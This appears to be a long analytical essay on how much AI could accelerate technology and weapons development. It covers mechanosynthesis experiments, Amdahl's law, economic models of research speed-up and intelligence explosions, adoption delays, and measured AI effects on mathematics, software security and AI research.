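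The main difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement keeps changing. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, a review of two decades of work at the University of Nottingham, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) report that the tip often drops a clump when they try to deposit single copper atoms in a row. They also describe failing to put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon, a basic way to correct mistakes. Two other groups later managed it within months of each other, so one skilled team's failure to find a method was poor evidence that none existed.

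CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include the longtime Drexler allies Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, has a way to avoid the tip problem. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They replace the sharp tip with a silicon chip that has a flat, clean end, and scatter tall, identical molecules on the surface below. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing tip that can both image the chip and react with it. The researchers line up a molecule with a chosen atom on the chip, switch off the voltage, press the two together and pull them apart. They then image the chip with a fresh molecule to see what changed.

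Two papers extend the method from removing hydrogen to adding carbon and removing silicon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) removed pairs of hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses and then placed pairs of carbon atoms in the gaps. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon.

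| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms in a prepared gap | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four | 4 K | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the neighbouring pair too | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
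| Place a pair of carbon atoms on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| The same, at a higher temperature | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These results contradict the strongest form of Smalley's second objection. The reactions happen on dry surfaces in a vacuum, with no enzyme, and a simple push and pull usually gives the intended product. One of the products, a four-carbon chain attached to silicon at both ends, had never been reported.

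The list of reactions is still short, and the structures are tiny. The largest carbon pattern is an X of 18 atoms on the surface, and the longest silicon sequence removed about ten atoms. The higher of the two temperatures is −196°C. Each molecule makes one transfer, and then the researchers have to move to a new one. The company hopes to sell the technology, holds patents on it, and keeps the data behind the silicon work as its intellectual property.

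Errors would also add up. At 93 percent success per step, a structure that needed 100 steps would come out perfect less than once in a thousand attempts. The National Research Council had warned that complex products would need error correction for this reason. Blue and colleagues made a start on error correction by removing a misplaced silicon atom.

AI is starting to do some of the skilled work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can position individual molecules. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), Cheng, Xu and colleagues at Boston College let language models prepare a microscope's tip, which can take an expert hours of trial and error. After some training from a human, GPT-5.6 Sol did it unaided in 71 minutes.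 Claude Opus 5 did it in 116 minutes with a different tip, despite a jammed motor that it had been warned about in the prompt.

The models did worse with faults that the instrument did not measure. Nobody told the AI when the motor first jammed, so it guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and ordered longer moves. In another run, the researchers had secretly bent the tip. The AI noticed a problem and stopped, but never identified it, and the human expert who took over could not get a full image either. Even ordinary steps had unpredictable results. One voltage pulse spoiled the tip, and the next, identical pulse sharpened it. A more intelligent system might make better guesses, but it would still have to check the result of each step.

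Alonso Perez and colleagues consider it an open question for the next decade and beyond whether AI control of the tip, with error correction, could eventually allow atom-by-atom assembly of objects large enough to see. They think anything resembling atomically precise manufacturing would need a system of automated decisions around the microscope. Drexler's factory would also need enormous numbers of arms working in parallel, and a way to make them. No one attempted either in the 2025 and 2026 experiments.

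### Experiments that would change minds

Skeptics should become less doubtful if a machine built by mechanosynthesis assembled something itself, even one replacement tool, because the output Drexler projects depends on machines making more machines. A more modest result would be a tool that researchers could recharge and use thousands of times near room temperature to build a solid object several layers high, correcting mistakes along the way.

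Advocates should lose confidence if the list of reliable reactions stopped growing. One possible early sign is that Cowie and colleagues succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to lengthen the first carbon pair but only 84 percent when they lengthened its neighbour. They suggest that the new carbon sometimes bonds to the adjacent chain. With only 32 attempts, the drop could be chance. But if success kept falling as structures became more crowded, and new tools did not help, Smalley's view that the list is short would look roughly right.

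How quickly a superintelligence could find a route depends on how much calculation can replace trial and error. The evidence so far is mixed. For a carbon pair to transfer, a carbon-germanium bond in the tool has to break before the new carbon-silicon bond does. Simple calculations put the two bonds within about 1 percent of each other in strength, with the germanium bond slightly stronger, yet in the experiments on prepared silicon the germanium bond nearly always broke. More detailed simulations reproduced this result. Blue and colleagues correctly predicted that replacing the germanium atom with carbon would make the tool pull silicon atoms off the chip instead of leaving carbon behind. After they made that change and shortened the molecule's legs, the tool did so every time.

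A better test would be to have an AI design several hundred new tools and, before any laboratory made them, record what each should do. If nearly all of them worked the first time, a superintelligence might be able to work out most of the steps by computation. If most failed for reasons no one could have calculated in advance, progress would depend on how fast laboratories could make and test the next batch.

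## Models of how far research can be sped up

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with engineers spending eight years thinking (analysing, designing and writing software) and two building and testing prototypes. If AI made all the thinking instantaneous, the programme would still take two years. That is five times faster, and no further improvement in the AI's thinking would shorten it.

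This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer does nothing for the parts of a program that must run in sequence. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If thinking makes up 80 percent of the work (p = 0.8), doing it ten times faster makes the whole programme 3.6 times faster, and doing it a hundred times faster makes the programme 4.8 times faster. However fast the thinking gets, the programme can't become more than five times faster. To make the whole programme ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90 percent of the work, even if it did that part instantly. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses the same arithmetic in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue against the idea that AI could improve itself without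 limit.

The law is based on a fixed division between thinking and testing, but in real engineering, better thinking can reduce the number of tests needed.

### Better choices, more test rigs and shorter tests

A hypothetical device needs 20 improvements, each building on the one before. Every trial takes a month, and one in ten succeeds. With one test rig, each improvement takes ten trials on average, so the device takes about 200 months, or nearly 17 years. An engineer who always chose the right design would need only 20 trials, which would take 20 months.

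Using ten rigs works almost as well, even without better choices about what to test. The chance that all ten fail in a given month is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so each improvement takes 1.54 months on average and all 20 take about 31 months.

| Test rigs | Share of trials that succeed | Length of a trial | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 month | 200 months |
| 1 | 50% | 1 month | 40 months |
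| 1 | 100% | 1 month | 20 months |
| 10 | 10% | 1 month | 31 months |
| 100 | 10% | 1 month | 20 months |
| 1 | 10% | ¼ month | 50 months |
| 10 | 10% | ¼ month | 8 months |
| 1 | 100% | ¼ month | 5 months |

Intelligence and extra rigs both reduce the time lost to failed trials, so a country that already has one gains less from the other. Perfect judgement makes a one-rig programme ten times faster, but only cuts a ten-rig programme from 31 months to 20. A rich military that already tests many designs at once would therefore gain less from superintelligence than a poor one. The improvements have to come one after another, so getting below 20 months requires shorter trials or fewer steps, however good the judgement or however many rigs there are.

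One way simulation can help is by weeding out bad designs before anyone builds them. If ten of 100 candidates are good, a simulator that passes every good design and rejects nine in ten bad ones leaves 19 to test. Just over half of those trials succeed, and one rig finishes in 38 months.

Simulation can also reduce the number of steps, if engineers trust it enough to make several improvements on the computer before they build anything. Suppose they build and test five improvements at a time, and a failed test doesn't reveal which of the five was wrong. If each simulated improvement has a 90 percent chance of working in reality, all five work 59 percent of the time, and the whole device takes about seven months. If each has only a 50 percent chance, all five work about 3 percent of the time, and the device takes 128 months, compared with 40 if engineers tested one improvement at a time. An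 accurate simulator can therefore reduce the total time below the 20-month floor, but relying too much on a mediocre one can waste years. Engineers need real tests to find out how accurate their simulator is.

### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else the task needs. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

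- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and hardware works at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another
- missing data, as in particle physics, where clever theorists cannot choose between theories without a bigger accelerator
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

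Amodei expects these limits to slow research most at first, and less as AI finds ways around some of them. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. He guesses that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, even though both would be at least a hundred times faster than today's progress. He thinks experiments and hardware need a certain number of rounds, each with an unavoidable delay, but that researchers could run many projects side by side. In the trial-and-error example, researchers with enough rigs could develop a hundred devices in the same time as one, but none would be ready before the twentieth month.

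His evidence comes from biology. He notes that a small number of researchers make most of the big discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks that most such discoveries don't depend on one another. The parts of a single weapon are less independent. A missile interceptor needs a sensor, a motor and a guidance system that work together, so it can't be finished until all three are ready.

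Some of the human constraints Amodei describes would matter less in a weapons programme. He assumes an AI that respects the law and people's wishes, but a government that feared losing a war could waive many of its own rules.

Dario Amodei expects AI to go on improving itself but to run into limits unrelated to intelligence, according to a footnote quoted in LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*. A commenter there replies that nobody can be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be worked around. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats today's delays as permanent, but it doesn't establish how quickly AI would find the workarounds. That speed matters a great deal if the leading country is only a year or two ahead.

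### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a century of progress in a decade, in the Forethought paper, starts from a formula that economists use for the growth of ideas:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as technology advances, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

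The evidence for a positive β is strong. Much of it was collected in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They estimated that the effective number of researchers had grown about twentyfold since 1930 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Thorstad cites their finding that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because companies spent vastly more on them. He also cites a study which found that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

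MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and colleagues in setting λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4. With those values, each time the level of technology doubles, keeping up the same pace of progress takes about nine times as much research effort.

They then calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Making progress ten times faster straight away requires effort to rise by a factor of 10^(4/3), or about 21.5, because some of the added work is duplicated. Holding that pace for ten years while ideas get harder to find requires effort to keep growing by about 40 percent a year, which is another factor of 29. The total increase is about 620-fold. A more exact calculation has effort doubling every year, which is a roughly 1,000-fold increase over the decade.

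They expect AI to supply much more than that. Their conservative scenario begins when AI systems contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. From then on, AI becomes 2.5 times more efficient every year and the computing power for running it doubles every year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which works out to more than 300 years of progress under the formula. Later in the paper they describe the conservative growth as ten-billion-fold, but their growth rates give ten-million-fold.

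This calculation treats research as pure thinking. To account for laboratory and other physical work, the paper assumes that thinking makes up 70 percent of research effort and physical inputs 30 percent, roughly how American research budgets divide between labour and everything else. It combines the two as thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the paper estimates that thinking would have to grow 10,000-fold for the same speed-up. Ten-million-fold growth is still 1,000 times that.

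A footnote describes a less favourable model, which it credits to the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose AI researchers first do the work that can be split among many of them, and the remaining work increasingly consists of waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. If progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort, ten-million-fold growth in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear" on those assumptions.

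They also respond to the worry about experiments by arguing that AI could mine old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human labour into designing the rest. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics and medicine made no progress.

The argument about averages works for the economy but not for a particular weapon. In this model, technology normally advances by 1.25 percent a year, so a century of progress makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive. The formula doesn't determine whether that gain includes a way to track submarines. If tracking them requires a sensor that engineers have to test at sea for years, a revolution in mathematics might not speed up its development.

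### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The disagreement between the camps depends most on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is above 1, plenty of thinking can compensate for a lack of laboratories, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits research output. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for thinking and physical inputs, σ is exactly 1.

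Suppose that thinking grows a millionfold while the laboratories stay as they are, again with a 70–30 split at the start. The results for different values of σ, before ideas start getting harder to find, are:

| σ | Growth in research effort | Initial speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 560,000-fold | about 20,000-fold |
| 1 | about 16,000-fold | about 1,400-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
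| 0 | none | none |

At σ = 0.5 the formula for research effort becomes 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/s), which is Amdahl's law with p at 70 percent. Two people who agree about how capable AI will become, how fast it will multiply and how hard ideas are to find can therefore differ about the speed-up by a factor of more than 500 if one thinks σ is 1 and the other thinks it is 0.5.

The value of 1 cannot hold indefinitely in work like the trial-and-error example, where 20 trials of a month each take at least 20 months, however much thinking is done. But it might hold over the range that matters, since a tenfold speed-up is far less than a 1,400-fold one. The number of laboratories would also not stay fixed for a decade, because a government could build more.

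Nobody has measured σ for weapons research. The closest attempt is for AI research, where the equipment is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds by buying much more computing power per researcher, it is probably treating the two as substitutes. On that basis, they estimated σ at 2.58.

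They then tried a version of the model that counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of how much computing power it had. These are experiments on systems close in size to the largest one, so they need more computing power as AI systems grow. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

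Each version of the model uses the same 27 observations, one per company per year. The data on how much computing power companies used for research are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 at a third of what it used for training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this effectively assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

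*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that both of them co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would do no harm, but a ratio that changed from year to year would. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure what each achieves. A defence laboratory could run the same experiment with engineers and test rigs.

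### AI that improves AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario does not need an intelligence explosion. Many other forecasts, including Aschenbrenner's, do.

Thorstad objects that such an explosion requires extraordinary growth, sustained for long enough to carry AI far beyond human ability. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks bottlenecks and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow the process long before that. He warns against extending such curves, citing a 1960 model of world population that fitted past growth well but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

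That comparison is a good reason to distrust predictions of infinite growth, but a weaker argument against a large increase that later levels off. World population did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. An intelligence explosion that leveled off could still change the military balance.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI self-improvement would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates if each round produces a larger gain than the last, even as ideas get harder to find. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. By their rough calculation, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

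Cunningham and colleagues put the recent figure at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and over the same period the company's models had gained 16 points. Compounded 16 times, 9 percent comes to about fourfold. The researchers think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising, which an average over 16 points would hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

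Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up weapons development. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in such tasks than across the board. That would help much more with cyberattacks, cryptography and some kinds of design than with judging whether a prototype will survive in salt water.

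*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI progress, which correspond to the two variables in Amdahl's law. Making AI more efficient at research tasks it can already do raises s, and reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do raises p. If research needs every task, efficiency gains soon stop helping unless the human share keeps shrinking. The model deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so its results cover when AI can replace human researchers but not when it can do without experiments.

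In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. A company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one, though many models treat improvement as continuous. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite.

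He illustrates this with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on them then achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than three months, growth levels off at a sixteenfold increase in speed each year, which is still enormous.

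Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. Rewriting the software around an AI system can take seconds, but he doubts this would achieve much without changes to the system itself. He suggests growth could speed up as machines replace human researchers, settle at a much faster exponential rate and then level off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence itself, because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data.

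The minimum also affects how much of an advantage a lead gives. If AI research capacity doubles every three months in both countries, a country with a six-month lead has four times its rival's capacity. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader has about 8,000 times as much. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore holds only if generation times are short and the leader can turn the extra research into weapons before the rival catches up or growth levels off.

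Running more AI researchers in parallel might not shorten each round of research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers tools that let more researchers work usefully at once. If those tools improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, progress may take longer to become explosive, or automation may only raise its steady rate.

### Adoption

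A finished design still has to reach the people who will use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this step matters most. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. In Narayanan's example, language models are the invention and an AI program for writing code is the product. Adoption starts when a few people use the program to make simple apps, and goes further as people adapt to what it makes possible. Each stage moves at its own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in fields where mistakes can cause serious harm lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast people can change the way they work. They also reject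 scenarios of very rapid AI progress, and in *AI as Normal Technology* they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

Their argument about adoption doesn't depend on that last claim. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop and another ten to produce in quantity, distribute and learn to use. Even if AI made development instantaneous, the whole process would be only twice as fast. Similarly, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the pace of AI research depends on its slowest component.

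The argument is strongest where many people have to change how they work. Much of the delay in civilian life comes from regulators, lawsuits and customers who see no reason to switch. A defence ministry can order its forces to adopt a new technology, and the fear of defeat gives it a reason to hurry, but its officers still have to learn to use it. The number of people involved also varies greatly between weapons. A few hundred specialists might be enough to use a new cyberweapon, while a missile defence covering a continent would need factories, launch sites, radars and crews. Commanders would also have to trust the missile defence enough to risk their cities on it.

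## Measured effects of AI on research and engineering

Researchers can measure how much time today's weaker AI systems save, but not what a superintelligence would do for a weapons programme, because nobody has built a superintelligence. By late 2026, the savings were largest where a computer could check an answer quickly, and much smaller where someone had to build and test a physical object.

### Mathematics and software

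Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check proofs written in Lean. OpenAI's models have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and settled how quickly the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that the number of steps grows as n^2.25 for tables with n rows and n columns. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI published the faster method in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can do better.

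Factoring a large number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and one multiplication confirms the answer. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that two engineers using AI coding agents each broke the public factoring record in September. The previous record, an 829-bit number, had stood since 2020. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and the engineers used otherwise idle machines.

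Large software projects have also become much faster. GitHub, which makes tools for programmers, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI agents, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which makes the project roughly three to seven times faster, but no team did the same rewrite without AI for comparison. Rewrites also suit AI unusually well, because engineers can run the old program beside the new one and see where they differ.

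### The backlog of unfixed flaws

In computer security, AI has sped up only one step, finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the security flaws in a test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to find flaws in important software so that maintainers can fix them.

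In Anthropic's Glasswing project, finding security flaws soon proved easier than fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a review of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November the ledger contained 5,276 genuine, distinct flaws. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and not yet reported the remaining 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that in the eight weeks before that date, Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by 11,813 while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

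VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, chose the least flattering count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article in German, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 repaired flaws, because it includes those that maintainers repaired without replying to the report. That is still only about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard lists as reported.

The first delay comes from checking possible flaws. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. It then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking. When VulnCheck wrote its review, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as low in severity.

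AI can also write repairs, but these need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack while keeping the program's behavior unchanged. Both have since been superseded, and newer models may do better. A slower process can also work better. KIberblick's staff run a much smaller search and verify each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of their 120 reports.

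Amdahl's law predicts this kind of backlog, but the backlog slows defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to confirm a flaw, write and test a repair, and get everyone to install it, while attackers need only one flaw that works. A country with a lead in AI might therefore gain more, and sooner, from breaking into software than from protecting it. VulnCheck found that attackers had publicly exploited only two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence of what a government might do with flaws it kept secret.

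### AI research

Experiments on AI systems take longer to check than proofs, but they don't need a physical workshop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses such experiments. It used eight open-ended tasks in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist manipulation. The AI under test proposed one experiment at a time and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had one powerful graphics chip, 40 hours of computing time and 120 hours in total.

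Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the AI with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning that it typically reached the same score in less than half the computing time. Because there were so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

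The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Newer models reach a good answer much sooner, but their best answers improve at the old pace. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent one.

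TasteVal also provides evidence on how far calculation can replace trial and error. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the next score will equal the last and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. An AI that could predict test results this well for aircraft or sensors would need far fewer prototypes.

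Aircraft and sensors would be harder, though, because they have no equivalent of the TasteVal tasks' clear score, which usually takes under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment. In a programme that has the budget for only three prototypes, mistaking luck for progress would waste far more than a few hours of computing.

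In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

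Ordinary human research, rather than work by AI researchers, may explain the change. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models successfully, then applied two years of human research all at once, so much of the steep line is catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text, and that Toby Ord suspects the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the curve's shape.

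Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. Lorica (2026) gives an example from OpenAI in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

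### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The most direct evidence about a whole research organisation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that the company's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the change was due to AI.

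If the attribution is right, individual researchers' productivity must have far more than doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the gain by working backwards from the doubling. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better methods require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

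If ten times as much thinking only doubles the pace of research, that suggests a bottleneck, but it's unclear how severe. Cotra's calculation assumes that thinking can substitute for experiments fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ is instead 0.5 and thinking starts as 70 percent of research effort, ten times as much thinking makes research 2.7 times as fast, which is also within Cotra's range of two to three. Both assumptions therefore fit the present almost equally well. But without more experiments, research could never become more than about 3.3 times as fast if σ is 0.5, whereas it could keep accelerating if σ is 1.

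Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the doubling rules out the strictest theories, in which a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have stopped progress from accelerating. The doubling doesn't rule out a shortage that begins to matter later, which Davidson always thought more likely.

Others doubt that AI researchers caused the doubling. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI agents were too weak then to explain that. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount, but only in late 2025, so the company may have benefited late from the same technique. METR's researchers saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give their conclusion more weight, but the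 public numbers fit both accounts.

### Making and testing physical things

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, two researchers and a guest scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, tried to estimate how far AI had moved science ahead of schedule (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). They imagined an analyst in 2010 or 2015 extending the trends of the time.

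| Achievement | Earlier rate of progress | When the old trend would have reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes nearly as accurately as experiments | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016 | 2070s |
| Simulating weather 45,000 times faster | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | About 2045 |
| Predicting nearly 400,000 new stable materials | About 2,500 a year | After more than a century |

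These gains are enormous, and simulating complicated physics matters directly to weapons design. But all three achievements are predictions, and the first two depended on data that people had spent decades collecting. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from structures that laboratories had measured one by one. Engineers have no such data when they design a vehicle for conditions that no one has measured.

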